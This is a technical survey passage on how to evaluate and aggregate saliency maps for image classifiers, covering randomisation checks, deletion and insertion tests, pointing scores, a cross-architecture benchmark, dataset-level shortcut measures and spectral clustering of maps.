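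effect(x) = sum over t of [map(x, model trained on t) − map(x, random model)] × P(t | x)

The original tests covered only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which trained and untrained networks should respond to different parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso after training, but both pictures when the weights were random. Plain gradient maps did the same, so both methods passed.

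This reply narrows the original conclusion but does not overturn it. Guided backpropagation maps can evidently depend on what a network has learned, so the method is more than an edge detector. But Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods, relied mainly on example maps, and agree that a method independent of the model is useless for debugging. On a photograph with one central object, a guided backpropagation map looks much the same whether or not the network has been trained, so an auditor who has only such photographs will learn little from it. A fairer test uses images containing at least two things the model might use.

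The randomisation test is also a poor way to rank the methods that pass it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured the fall in class probability. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP, which do badly under randomisation, clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients here. One reason is that noise does well in the randomisation test. Researchers often compare maps with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that contains the factor

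(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For a map of pure noise the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is too, and the useless map passes with a near-perfect score.

The other reason is that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map stays dark there before and after the scrambling. Strong features also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of features, but one group is at least ten times as strong as the other. If random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects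 a map at all, but that a bigger change does not mean a better method.

Whether a method passes a randomisation test depends on how the auditor compares the maps. In the 2018 experiments, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer that produces its own maps. After full randomisation, their cosine similarity with the originals was still 0.963, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. RISE maps showed the same pattern. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions instead of SSIM. For an audit, it makes sense to keep the signs where the method has them, compare rankings and top patches, and include an edge detector for reference.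 Passing is still only a minimum requirement because, as Sarpong and Commey note, a method can pass both randomisation tests and be uninformative for the task.

### Removing and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion tests change the image and leave the model as it is. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced them with RISE. In the deletion test, the auditor removes pixels from most to least salient and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so higher is better. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a typical recipe, which ranks each pixel by its largest absolute score across the colour channels and blurs the image by averaging over a window about a tenth of its width (23 pixels for a 224-pixel image).

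In the earlier two-input model, an object contributes 1 to the score and a tag contributes 0.5. Removing the object first lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5 and then to 0, which gives an area of 0.625. Removing the tag first lowers it from 1.5 to 1 and then to 0, which gives an area of 0.875. A smaller area is better on the deletion test, so integrated gradients, which ranks the object first, does better than the plain gradient, which ranks the tag first. But the test uses only the order of the inputs, so a map can do well on it and still hide a secondary shortcut. A map that gave the tag a score of zero would also get 0.625, although the tag supplies a third of the model's score.

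The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that replacements that remove more information also push the image further from anything the model has seen, so part of the fall in score may be a reaction to a strange image. Insertion starts from a strange image, so it favours maps that bring the model back to familiar input in the fewest steps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, adds that the result depends on the size of the patches and on whether the auditor follows the predicted class or the true one. It also describes how Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid strange images by removing the high-scoring pixels and retraining the network. Several methods did about as badly as random rankings, but retraining produces a different network from the one being audited.

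Deletion and insertion scores don't always agree. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compared nine kinds of map on 200 photographs of birds. The maps of one network, B-cos ViT, had the second-best deletion score, 14.7%, and the worst insertion score, 36.9%. Several of the nine methods come with their own networks, so these scores reflect differences between models as well as between maps. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the original definitions also treat missing pixels differently. Deletion sets them to zero, while insertion starts from a blurred image. A good score means less for a method trained to achieve it, such as the explainer of Schinagl and colleagues, so an auditor should judge that method by another test.

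### Pointing at the object

The pointing game asks whether the single highest-scoring pixel falls inside the labelled object, and the score is the fraction of images on which it does. The energy-based version uses the whole map:

energy score = (sum of saliency inside the object) / (sum of saliency over the image)

These scores measure where the maps point, but they cannot establish faithfulness because neither involves running the model on a changed image or comparing it with another model. For the Fisher vector classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, a faithful map peaks on the tag and counts as a miss, while a false map that outlines the horse counts as a hit. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that use an object's surroundings. A method that always highlights the object could not reveal shortcuts. A miss is also ambiguous, because the model may have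 used the background or the method may have put the evidence in the wrong place.

An older benchmark on chest X-rays could not resolve this ambiguity. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 images, and three others outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. Researchers compared maps from seven saliency methods with the first pair's outlines, and Grad-CAM on the DenseNet-121 CNN generally did best. Its overlap with those outlines, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was on average 24.0% lower than the other three radiologists' overlap (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%). Its pointing score was 29.4% lower, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM had higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings, consolidation and atelectasis.

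The maps were least accurate for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's peak fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Clinicians should therefore not read the bright area as an outline of the disease. It is unclear from these figures whether the network used the wrong area or Grad-CAM's coarse grid blurred the right one. The result is still discouraging for auditors, because tubes and other small artefacts are among the most likely shortcuts.

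### Small changes to the image

An auditor can hardly use a map that rearranges itself when the image changes imperceptibly. Max-sensitivity measures this instability as the largest change in the map over a few slightly altered copies of the image:

max-sensitivity = max over small changes d of ‖map(x + d) − map(x)‖

Software often rescales max-sensitivity, and a lower score means a more stable map. But a map that is the same for every image is perfectly stable, so a low score doesn't show that a map reflects the model. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised Inception one layer after another, the max-sensitivity of integrated gradients rose only from 0.289 for the trained network to 0.318 once every layer was random, although the network had lost everything it had learned. A high score may come from the model rather than the saliency method, since the model's gradient may change sharply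 between nearly identical images.

### Thirteen methods on eight architectures

Most of the early evidence came from CNNs. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a benchmark that covers one CNN and seven transformers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each. They made saliency maps for the predicted class and took absolute values, so evidence against the class counted as much as evidence for it. They then ranked the methods by pointing score on each network and compared the rankings. The mean rank correlation between networks was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The correlation between ResNet-50 (the CNN) and EfficientViT-B2 (a transformer) was only 0.17.

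The table gives their results for two methods that need little computation. "Peak" is the pointing score, with a box around the object as the target. "Energy" is the share of saliency inside the object's exact outline.

| Network | Type | Grad-CAM peak | Grad-CAM energy | SmoothGrad peak | SmoothGrad energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | attention across the whole image | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
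| Swin-B | attention within windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | attention to a reduced grid | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | windows plus a coarse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| MobileViT-v2 | part CNN, part transformer | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
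| Chance | | about 0.6 | 0.18 | about 0.6 | 0.18 |

Randomly placed points landed inside the boxes 61% of the time, because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. Grad-CAM's 0.55 for the peak on EfficientViT-B2 is therefore worse than picking a pixel at random. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less computation, and which lets every cell of the last grid draw on the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues found that feature strength varied about half as much across that grid in EfficientViT as in Swin. Grad-CAM relies on a feature's position in the grid to show where its evidence lies, but in EfficientViT the position doesn't show this.

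Grad-CAM's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because only 51% to 60% of its saliency lies on the object in the three networks where it scores 1.00. The benchmark computed energy scores for six methods, and none exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies where SmoothGrad takes the mean, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Some of the saliency outside the object's outline may be correct, because ImageNet models can also use backgrounds.

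Stability also varied with the network. Grad-CAM++ was much less stable on ViT-B/16, where its average max-sensitivity was 17.2, than on ResNet-50, where it was 0.19. Its formula divides by a sum of higher derivatives that can pass through zero. Nishankar and colleagues think this is more likely when all the patches interact. A few images dominate the ViT-B/16 average. In a repeat on 100 images, the median was 2.0 and the worst value was 523. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its pointing score of 0.64 was close to chance.

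The benchmark measured faithfulness by removing random sets of 224 pixels and correlating each set's total saliency with the change in the model's output. Each method's average correlation was between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The settings probably explain much of this. Each set covered less than half a percent of the image, and with only 20 sets per image, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.23, almost exactly what the researchers observed. The results are better evidence that the test was weak than that all thirteen methods are equally unfaithful.

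The networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not account for every difference. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared models of different scales and found what its title states.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, September 2026) presents a form of LRP for transformers that AttnLRP does not cover. It breaks attention into four kinds of operation (linear maps, products of two activations, normalisations and rearrangements) and gives each a rule for passing relevance back. HiLRP's pointing score on EfficientViT-B2 is 0.97, against Grad-CAM's 0.55. That comparison exaggerates HiLRP's advantage, since SmoothGrad scores 0.92 on the same model, and on ViT-B/16 HiLRP scores 0.70 to Grad-CAM's 0.93. The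 study shares its lead author and most of its baseline scores with the August benchmark, so it does not confirm that benchmark independently.

The HiLRP study's most useful result is that invalid maps can still score well on the pointing game. LRP scores should add up to the class score. When the researchers applied AttnLRP to five networks for which it lacks some of the rules, the scores added up to zero on four of them and to 3.08 times the class score on the fifth. These maps still scored between 0.80 and 0.98 on the pointing game. Adding up a map's scores is therefore a quick way to catch an error that the pointing game misses. HiLRP's own maps also fall short at the pixels, where they add up to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the class score. The study also tested a fixed bright spot in the centre of the frame, which depends on neither the image nor the model. The spot beat every real method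 on two other measures of localisation.

The HiLRP study also compared maps with estimated Shapley values for segments of 50 images. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation was 0.42 for HiLRP, 0.32 for SmoothGrad and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On a small Swin network, HiLRP and Grad-CAM scored about the same, at 0.53 and 0.52. Unlike the pointing game, this comparison doesn't require assuming that the model relies on the object. It is therefore the best evidence here that Grad-CAM's maps are inaccurate on linear attention, and that EfficientViT is not simply using the background.

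### Choosing a method for a given network

An auditor should first rule out methods that don't suit the model's architecture, then test the rest on the model itself. Grad-CAM is a reasonable first choice for CNNs and for most transformers with ordinary softmax attention, where Nishankar and colleagues also recommend it as a default that takes little compute. SmoothGrad is a useful second method because it works at the level of pixels. The two are about equally good on PVT-v2. For networks with linear attention, the auditor should drop Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ and start with SmoothGrad, adding HiLRP if its rules cover the network. Grad-CAM++ is also a bad choice for transformers in which every patch attends to every other. Attention rollout is stable, but that is little help in an audit because it cannot separate one class from another.

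An audited model and its training data may differ from those in the benchmark, which covers only eight networks. The auditor should therefore randomise the model's weights and confirm that the maps change, using images with more than one plausible cue. If the method is supposed to be complete, the auditor should also check that the scores add up to the total the method specifies. The maps can then be compared directly with occlusion maps for a sample of 50 images, which take about nine minutes to compute at the benchmark's speed. If covering a highly ranked region doesn't change the output, the auditor should try another kind of replacement and cover the region together with any similar cues, since redundant cues can mask each other's effects. If the output still doesn't change, the map is probably wrong about that region.

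## Measuring reliance on a named region across a dataset

If an auditor has a mask marking the suspected artefact in every image, they can reduce the saliency maps for a whole dataset to one number. That number depends on how they score each map and how they combine the scores, and either choice can reverse the conclusion.

### Scoring one map

Let A be the pixels inside the mask, |A| their number, and N the number of pixels in the image. Four scores are in common use:

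mean saliency in the mask = (sum of saliency over A) / |A|

share of total saliency = (sum of saliency over A) / (sum of saliency over the image)

share of the most salient pixels = (number of top pixels inside A) / (number of top pixels)

saliency-to-area ratio = (share of total saliency) / (|A| / N)

Mean saliency is in the map's own units, so it can be compared between images only when their maps share a scale. The share of total saliency is the energy score with the artefact in place of the object. It doesn't depend on the map's scale, but it grows with the mask, since even a uniform map puts 40% of its saliency in a mask that covers 40% of the image. The saliency-to-area ratio corrects for this by dividing the share by the fraction of the image that the mask covers, so a uniform map always gets 1. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar ratio for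 objects with bounding boxes, dividing the mean saliency outside the box by the mean saliency inside it. A high value indicates that the model uses an object's surroundings.

The share of the most salient pixels that fall inside the region depends only on how the pixels rank, so a few extreme values can't dominate it. The auditor has to choose how many top pixels to count. Pfau and colleagues took the top 2%, which is about 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. With that cutoff, a tag of 20 by 20 pixels could never score above 0.4, however strongly the model relied on it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) avoids this by taking as many top pixels as the region's mask contains, so a perfect score is always possible.

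### Combining the images

Suppose two images have 100 pixels each and each saliency map sums to 1. In image A, a 10-pixel mask contains 0.30 of the saliency. In image B, a 40-pixel mask contains 0.05.

| | Image A | Image B | Average of the two scores | Both images pooled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean saliency in the mask | 0.03 | 0.00125 | 0.0156 | 0.007 |
| Share of total saliency | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
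| Share of area | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Saliency-to-area ratio | 3 | 0.125 | 1.56 | 0.7 |

Averaging the two ratios gives 1.56, so the artefact appears to receive 56% more saliency than its area would predict. Pooling the pixels first gives 0.35/2 divided by 50/200, or 0.7, so it appears to receive 30% less. The artefact's mean saliency reverses in the same way. It is above the all-pixel average of 0.01 when the two images' means are averaged, and below it when the pixels are pooled.

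Averaging the ratios counts every image equally, while pooling weights each ratio by the size of its mask, so image B counts four times as much as image A. An auditor who worries about a small tag that determines a few diagnoses should look at the ratios image by image, because large, harmless masks can outweigh the tag in the pooled ratio. But the ratios are unstable when masks are tiny. A one-pixel mask with 0.05 of the saliency would get a ratio of 5.

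Inverting the ratio can also change the conclusion. For the same two images, the outside-to-inside ratio of Bach and colleagues is 0.26 and 12.7. The average is 6.5, which suggests that most of the emphasis is outside the mask. The inside-to-outside ratio is 3.9 and 0.08, with an average of 2.0, which suggests that most of it is inside. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios removes this contradiction, but it fails when a mask contains no saliency. Plotting each image's ratio against the size of its mask would show the auditor how the ratio varies across images and with mask size, which either average hides.

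The scale of each map also affects the pooled ratio. If image B's map had the same pattern but summed to 10 instead of 1, pooling the raw values would give a ratio of 0.29. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) computes the share for each image before averaging, so that no image dominates just because its map has larger values. With a complete method, however, a map's sum reflects the model's score for that image, and an auditor may want high-scoring images to count for more.

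Auditors should also state how they treat positive and negative saliency. Suppose a mask contains saliency of +0.4 and −0.3, and the rest of the image +0.5 and −0.1. The mask's share is 20% if the auditor keeps the signs, 44% if they count only positive values and 54% if they take absolute values. *Attribution Through the Decoder* uses absolute values because it measures where saliency lies, regardless of sign. A score's name does not reliably indicate these choices. For example, the same paper uses "attribution mass ratio" for two different quantities and warns readers not to compare them.

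A ratio of 1 is not always a neutral benchmark. Photographers tend to put the subject in the centre, so a tag in the corner may score below 1 even when it affects the output. Scoring the same corner in untagged images gives the auditor a fairer comparison.

### Ink on skin photographs

Pfau and colleagues coined the term "global saliency" for such a summary in their 2019 study of ink on skin. Dermatologists draw on the skin to mark a lesion's location, and the marks can mislead a classifier. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) describes an experiment in which Winkler and colleagues tested a network on images of 130 lesions with and without surgical markings. The markings sharply lowered the network's specificity, the proportion of benign lesions it classified as benign.

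Pfau and colleagues had 12,563 clinical photographs in seven diagnostic classes. They trained a segmentation network to draw the ink masks, using 300 masks that they had generated with simple colour rules and checked by eye. They judged the network's masks to be as good as a person's for 95% of images, but had no hand-drawn masks for comparison.

They then trained a DenseNet-121 CNN on each of three versions of the data. The proportion of images with ink ranged from 48% for ordinary moles to 76% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous growth, in the original version. It was 66% for every class in a balanced version and 100% in an ink-only version, so ink could help predict the diagnosis only in the original. The three models performed about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.757, 0.746 and 0.753, so overall performance is unlikely to explain differences between their maps.

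The researchers computed maps with Grad-CAM and with a variant of gradient × input in which the classes compete for each pixel, then averaged the saliency on ink for each diagnosis. If a model uses ink to tell diagnoses apart, these averages should differ more between classes than in a model for which ink carries no information. The model trained on the original data showed more variation, apart from the "Other" class. Its saliency on ink was consistently higher for melanoma, and possibly for moles and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth.

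The variance between classes fell from 0.007 to 0.003 after the ink was balanced, but the change was not statistically significant (Levene's test, W = 1.04, P = 0.33). With only seven classes, the test had little chance of detecting a difference of this size, so the result does not show whether balancing had an effect.

The ink rates don't explain why melanoma stood out, because its images contained ink less often (58%) than those of most other classes. Pfau and colleagues suggested that the model confused ink with dark pigment. They reached this explanation by elimination and said it needed further experiments. To test one alternative, that the ink's appearance gave away the diagnosis, they trained a network on images with everything except the ink blanked out. It was right 28% of the time, no better than always choosing the most common class.

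They also tested whether high saliency on ink predicts mistakes, using models trained on a dataset enlarged by 8,000 images. They started with the tenth of validation images that had the least saliency on ink, raised the limit step by step, and measured accuracy each time. For melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, accuracy rose as they admitted images with more saliency on ink (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.806). For the other diagnoses it fell (τ = −0.889). A model that treats ink as evidence for melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis would show this pattern, because ink would push it towards the right answer for those two diagnoses and the wrong answer for the rest.

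The P-values, both below 0.0001, make this evidence look stronger than it is. Each subset contains all the images in the one before it, so the points on the curve are not independent, and the researchers chose the two diagnoses after seeing the saliency results. The relationship was also less regular across the whole validation set, without splitting by class, and two of the four combinations of saliency method and scoring rule did not predict errors there.

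The choice of score also affected the main comparison. When the score used the top 2% of pixels instead of mean saliency, Grad-CAM still separated the original model from the other two, but the gradient method no longer did. However, Grad-CAM's coarse grid can spread saliency from the ink to the lesion, or the reverse, because the two are often close together.

The study's most convincing evidence came from changing the images. Pfau and colleagues replaced everything except the ink with the average colour, which removed the lesion. The original model still kept its prediction for 52% of images, while the balanced model switched to "Other" for 79%. These percentages measure different things, and the blanked images look unlike anything in either model's training data, but a model that relied on the lesion should rarely keep its diagnosis without it.

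### Putting models on one scale

Pfau and colleagues expected a complete method to make normalisation unnecessary, because two models with the same spread of confidence should then have the same spread of total saliency. They compared the balanced and ink-only models using a Wilcoxon test, which compares paired values by rank, and found no difference in confidence (P = 0.67) but a clear difference in saliency (P < 0.0001). They concluded that an auditor must normalise each model's maps separately, even when the models are equally confident. The mismatch may arise because their gradient method is only approximately complete.

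Their normalisation was a z-score:

z = (mean saliency on ink − mean over all pixels) / standard deviation over all pixels

The z-score uses the mean and standard deviation of one model's saliency over every pixel in every image. If the mean is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.02 and ink averages 0.03, then z is 1. Doubling every saliency value leaves z at 1, as it should. But z also depends on how uneven the map is. If a second model puts the same share of saliency on ink but concentrates the rest in a few very bright spots, its standard deviation is larger and its z is lower. An auditor can guard against this by also reporting the share of total saliency on ink.

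### Tables of named segments

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, argue that a global saliency of 15 for ink means little unless the auditor can compare it with the figure for the lesion or for another model. Their Segment Attribution Tables therefore score every named part of an image. A segmentation model divides each image into parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", and the table records each part's mean saliency, rank within the image, size and position.

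For signed saliency maps, Hinns and Martens average the saliency over each segment and then take the absolute value. A segment whose pixels all have the same sign therefore ranks above one whose positive and negative values cancel out. This suppresses noise, but it can also hide a lesion whose saliency is positive at the edges and negative inside. They also widen each mask by two pixels, because saliency tends to be highest at the edges of segments and the masks are often slightly too small.

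Not every segment appears in every image, so an auditor can combine the tables in two ways. "Relative" aggregation averages a segment's saliency over only the images that contain it, while "absolute" aggregation averages over all images and counts the segment as zero where it is absent. Suppose a watermark has a mean saliency of 0.010 in 20 of 100 images, and eyes have 0.005 in all 100. The watermark scores 0.010 and ranks above the eyes under relative aggregation, but scores 0.002 and ranks below them under absolute aggregation. Relative aggregation is better for finding a rare shortcut, provided the auditor also reports how many images contain the segment.

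Hinns and Martens tested the tables on images of horses and zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra images. They trained a separate CNN for each proportion of watermarked zebras and examined all of them on watermarked test images. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the training zebras had one. At 25%, its average rank among the twelve segments was about 2.3, while accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between clean and watermarked test images. When the watermark became a perfect predictor, its rank improved only to 1.5, but the accuracy gap grew to 50 points because the model classified every unmarked zebra as a horse.

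The tables thus revealed the model's reliance on the watermark before accuracy changed much. But accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, so it is an insensitive measure to compare against. Pasting the watermark onto a clean image and recording the change in class score might have revealed the reliance just as early.

The researchers also made the watermark easier to find in the tables by including "watermark" among the segment names they requested. The segmentation model can choose segments without being given names, but an artefact it doesn't recognise gets no row. When it does recognise the artefact, named segments work well even if the artefact's position varies between images, whereas methods that cluster whole maps tend to split a moving watermark into one group for each position.

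In a second test, Hinns and Martens used photographs of six actions that usually occur in a particular setting, such as climbing on rock. They compared a CNN trained on these photographs with one also trained on photographs in unusual settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the second network gave the person more weight relative to other segments, and the weight on rock and water generally fell. But the person was the top segment in only one of the six tables. The second network was also trained with random cropping and flipping, so the change in settings may not account for the whole difference.

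### Maps for a class instead of an image

Pooled maps can reveal only cues that occur in the auditor's images. *Rethinking Interpretation* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) proposes computing one picture for each class to represent the patterns the model associates with that class in general.

The algorithm starts from a black image v. At each step it draws 128 images from the data, subtracts v from each, and averages the gradients of the network's error for the chosen class. It uses this average to change v so that the network becomes more likely to assign the class to the altered images. If the length of v (the square root of the sum of its squared values) exceeds 30, the algorithm then shrinks v. Without this cap, it could succeed by exaggerating a few values, which would produce no recognisable shape. After 650 steps, a refinement stage suppresses the parts of v to which the network's convolutional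 layers barely respond. The cycle runs twice.

Akhtar and Jalwana measured how reliably networks recognised the resulting pictures as the intended class for ten ImageNet classes. The network that produced the pictures scored 0.99 out of 1, as expected, because the algorithm is designed to achieve this. Other networks scored between 0.69 and 0.94, so the pictures contain patterns that several models share.

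This could, for example, help an audit find a backdoor, which an attacker creates by training a model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. Akhtar and Jalwana trained three such models. One answered "castle" for any picture containing a Nike logo, and its picture of the castle class showed visible traces of the logo. Averaging over ordinary photographs would not have revealed the logo's effect, because the logo isn't in them. However, Akhtar and Jalwana judged the traces by eye and did not study invisible triggers.

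Positions in a class picture don't correspond to positions in a real photograph, so an auditor can't score the picture with a mask or use it to measure how often a shortcut affects predictions. Class pictures are also slow to generate. Each took about 19 minutes for VGG-16, an older CNN, which comes to 13 days for the thousand classes of ImageNet. A model may still rely on a shortcut even if its class pictures are unclear. *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations* (2023) generated class pictures from an ordinary ResNet-18 and found nothing recognisable in them. The pictures became much clearer when the network was trained on images without backgrounds.

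### When background saliency is a fault

Many audits treat saliency outside the object as a sign of a bad model. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reflects this assumption in calling the share of saliency outside an expert's mask the "false positive attribution rate", although it also notes that a classifier may use information outside the annotated region.

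In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with computer-generated images of 82 kinds of German traffic sign. Three of the six datasets showed each sign in likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other three used random surroundings. The researchers trained three CNNs on each dataset, then measured the share of positive saliency that fell on the sign in 16,400 test images with likely surroundings.

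Networks trained with likely surroundings usually put more saliency on the background. With Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, this happened in eight of nine comparisons, and the share of saliency on the sign fell by 0.005 to 0.026. With Grad-CAM, it happened in seven of nine, and the share fell by up to 0.128. So the measure responds to a background that predicts the label.

These networks were also slightly more accurate on signs in likely surroundings, where real signs stand. Sielemann and colleagues found the advantage statistically significant (p = 0.0001), though they counted two versions of each trained network as separate pairs. The advantage was at most 0.04 percentage points, or about 20 of the 49,200 images in a test set. On signs in random surroundings, the same networks lost at most 0.08 points. The experiment shows that a network can put more saliency on the background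 without performing worse. Because every accuracy was above 99%, it can't show how much a background cue would help or harm on a harder task.

Background saliency can also change for reasons unrelated to a shortcut, which complicates audits. Networks trained on signs of a single shape put 0.027 to 0.080 more of their Kernel SHAP saliency on the sign than networks trained on all the shapes, a larger effect than that of the predictive background. Sielemann and colleagues think that distinguishing triangles from circles requires a network to use the boundary between sign and background. The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish, which may account for part of the difference.

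In the study, rectangular signs had the highest share of saliency, followed by circular and then triangular signs. This ranking may partly reflect the signs' areas, since a rectangle fills its bounding box, a circle fills 79% of it and a triangle fills half. Comparisons between networks on the same images don't have this problem.

Relying on the background was clearly a fault when models classified vehicles in radar images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) measured this reliance directly by removing the vehicle. The background alone gave 75.6% accuracy on scenes from the training set and 6.9% on new scenes, where guessing gives about 2.5%. Removing the background instead raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 points, to 30.8%.

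Whether a background cue is a fault thus depends on whether it still predicts the label where the model will be used.

Ordinary photographs fall between these cases. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points across 35 models. When the object was removed instead, six representative models still averaged 13.3% accuracy. For some classes, the surroundings are nearly enough to predict the label. According to *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), military uniforms seem to trigger the label "bearskin", a guardsman's tall fur hat, even when the hat is hidden.

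A model can also use the background without depending on it. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) compared 32 networks and found that the more powerful ones got more information from backgrounds alone, but were also better at recognising objects with the background removed or replaced. A high share of background saliency therefore doesn't show whether a model would cope with a new background.

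A model with low background saliency can still rely on the background, or on a poor cue within the object. *Lost in Context* (2024) gives the example of a photograph of a sofa by a lake, where the saliency map highlights the sofa even though the surroundings influence the prediction. Bach and colleagues found that their Fisher vector classifier made little use of the surroundings of sheep, but relied on the texture of the wool and largely ignored the animal's shape. Its average precision for sheep was 49.6%, compared with 74.0% for the deep network.

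Viviano and colleagues found a similar mismatch on real chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on data in which the direction of the X-ray beam predicted the diagnosis, and reversed that link in the test set. An ordinary network scored an AUC of 0.20. They trained another network to respond similarly whether or not the area outside an expert's boxes was scrambled, and it scored 0.68. Yet its integrated gradients maps overlapped less with the boxes (0.02, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary network). The samples were small and the reversal was extreme, but an auditor who ranked these two networks by saliency inside the boxes would have chosen the worse one.

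## Finding recurring patterns when the shortcut is unknown

An auditor who has no particular shortcut in mind, and so no mask to score or segment to name, can still look for groups of similar saliency maps. If a model recognises some horses by the animal and others by a line of text, its maps for horse pictures should fall into at least two groups. A person can then look at a few examples from each group instead of every map. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated this search with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy).

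### From maps to groups

The auditor applies SpRAy to one class at a time. They compute a map for every image of the class, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation, and shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by summing the scores in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid, and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

The program then links two maps if either is among the k maps most similar to the other. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of maps, which is about seven for 1,000 maps if the logarithm is natural.

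Take six invented maps of horse pictures, each shrunk to two cells, with k = 2:

| Map | Middle of the image | Lower left corner | Two nearest maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | B, C |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | A, C |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | B, A |
| D | 0.20 | 0.80 | E, F |
| E | 0.10 | 0.90 | F, D |
| F | 0.05 | 0.95 | E, D |

A, B and C all link to one another, and so do D, E and F, but no link joins the two triangles. With thousands of maps nobody could see this by eye, so the program works it out from a table called the graph Laplacian:

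L = D − W

W has a 1 for each pair of linked maps and 0 for every other pair. D has each map's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Map A's row of L is therefore (2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0).

To see why this table reveals the groups, give each map i a number v_i. Multiplying out gives

vᵀLv = sum over linked pairs of (v_i − v_j)²

This sum is zero only if linked maps have equal numbers. In the example, A, B and C can share one number and D, E and F another. These two numbers can be chosen independently, so two of L's six eigenvalues are zero (the full set is 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3). In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups.

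Real groups seldom separate completely. Suppose the model used both the horse and the corner in picture C, so that its scores are 0.52 and 0.48. Its nearest maps are now D and B, and the new link between C and D joins the triangles. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.44 separates them, with values of 1, 1 and 0.56 for A, B and C and −0.56, −1 and −1 for D, E and F.

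For larger problems, the program uses several eigenvectors, which give each map a short list of coordinates called its spectral embedding. A clustering method such as k-means then groups the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues also plotted the maps in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together, and looked at examples from each group.

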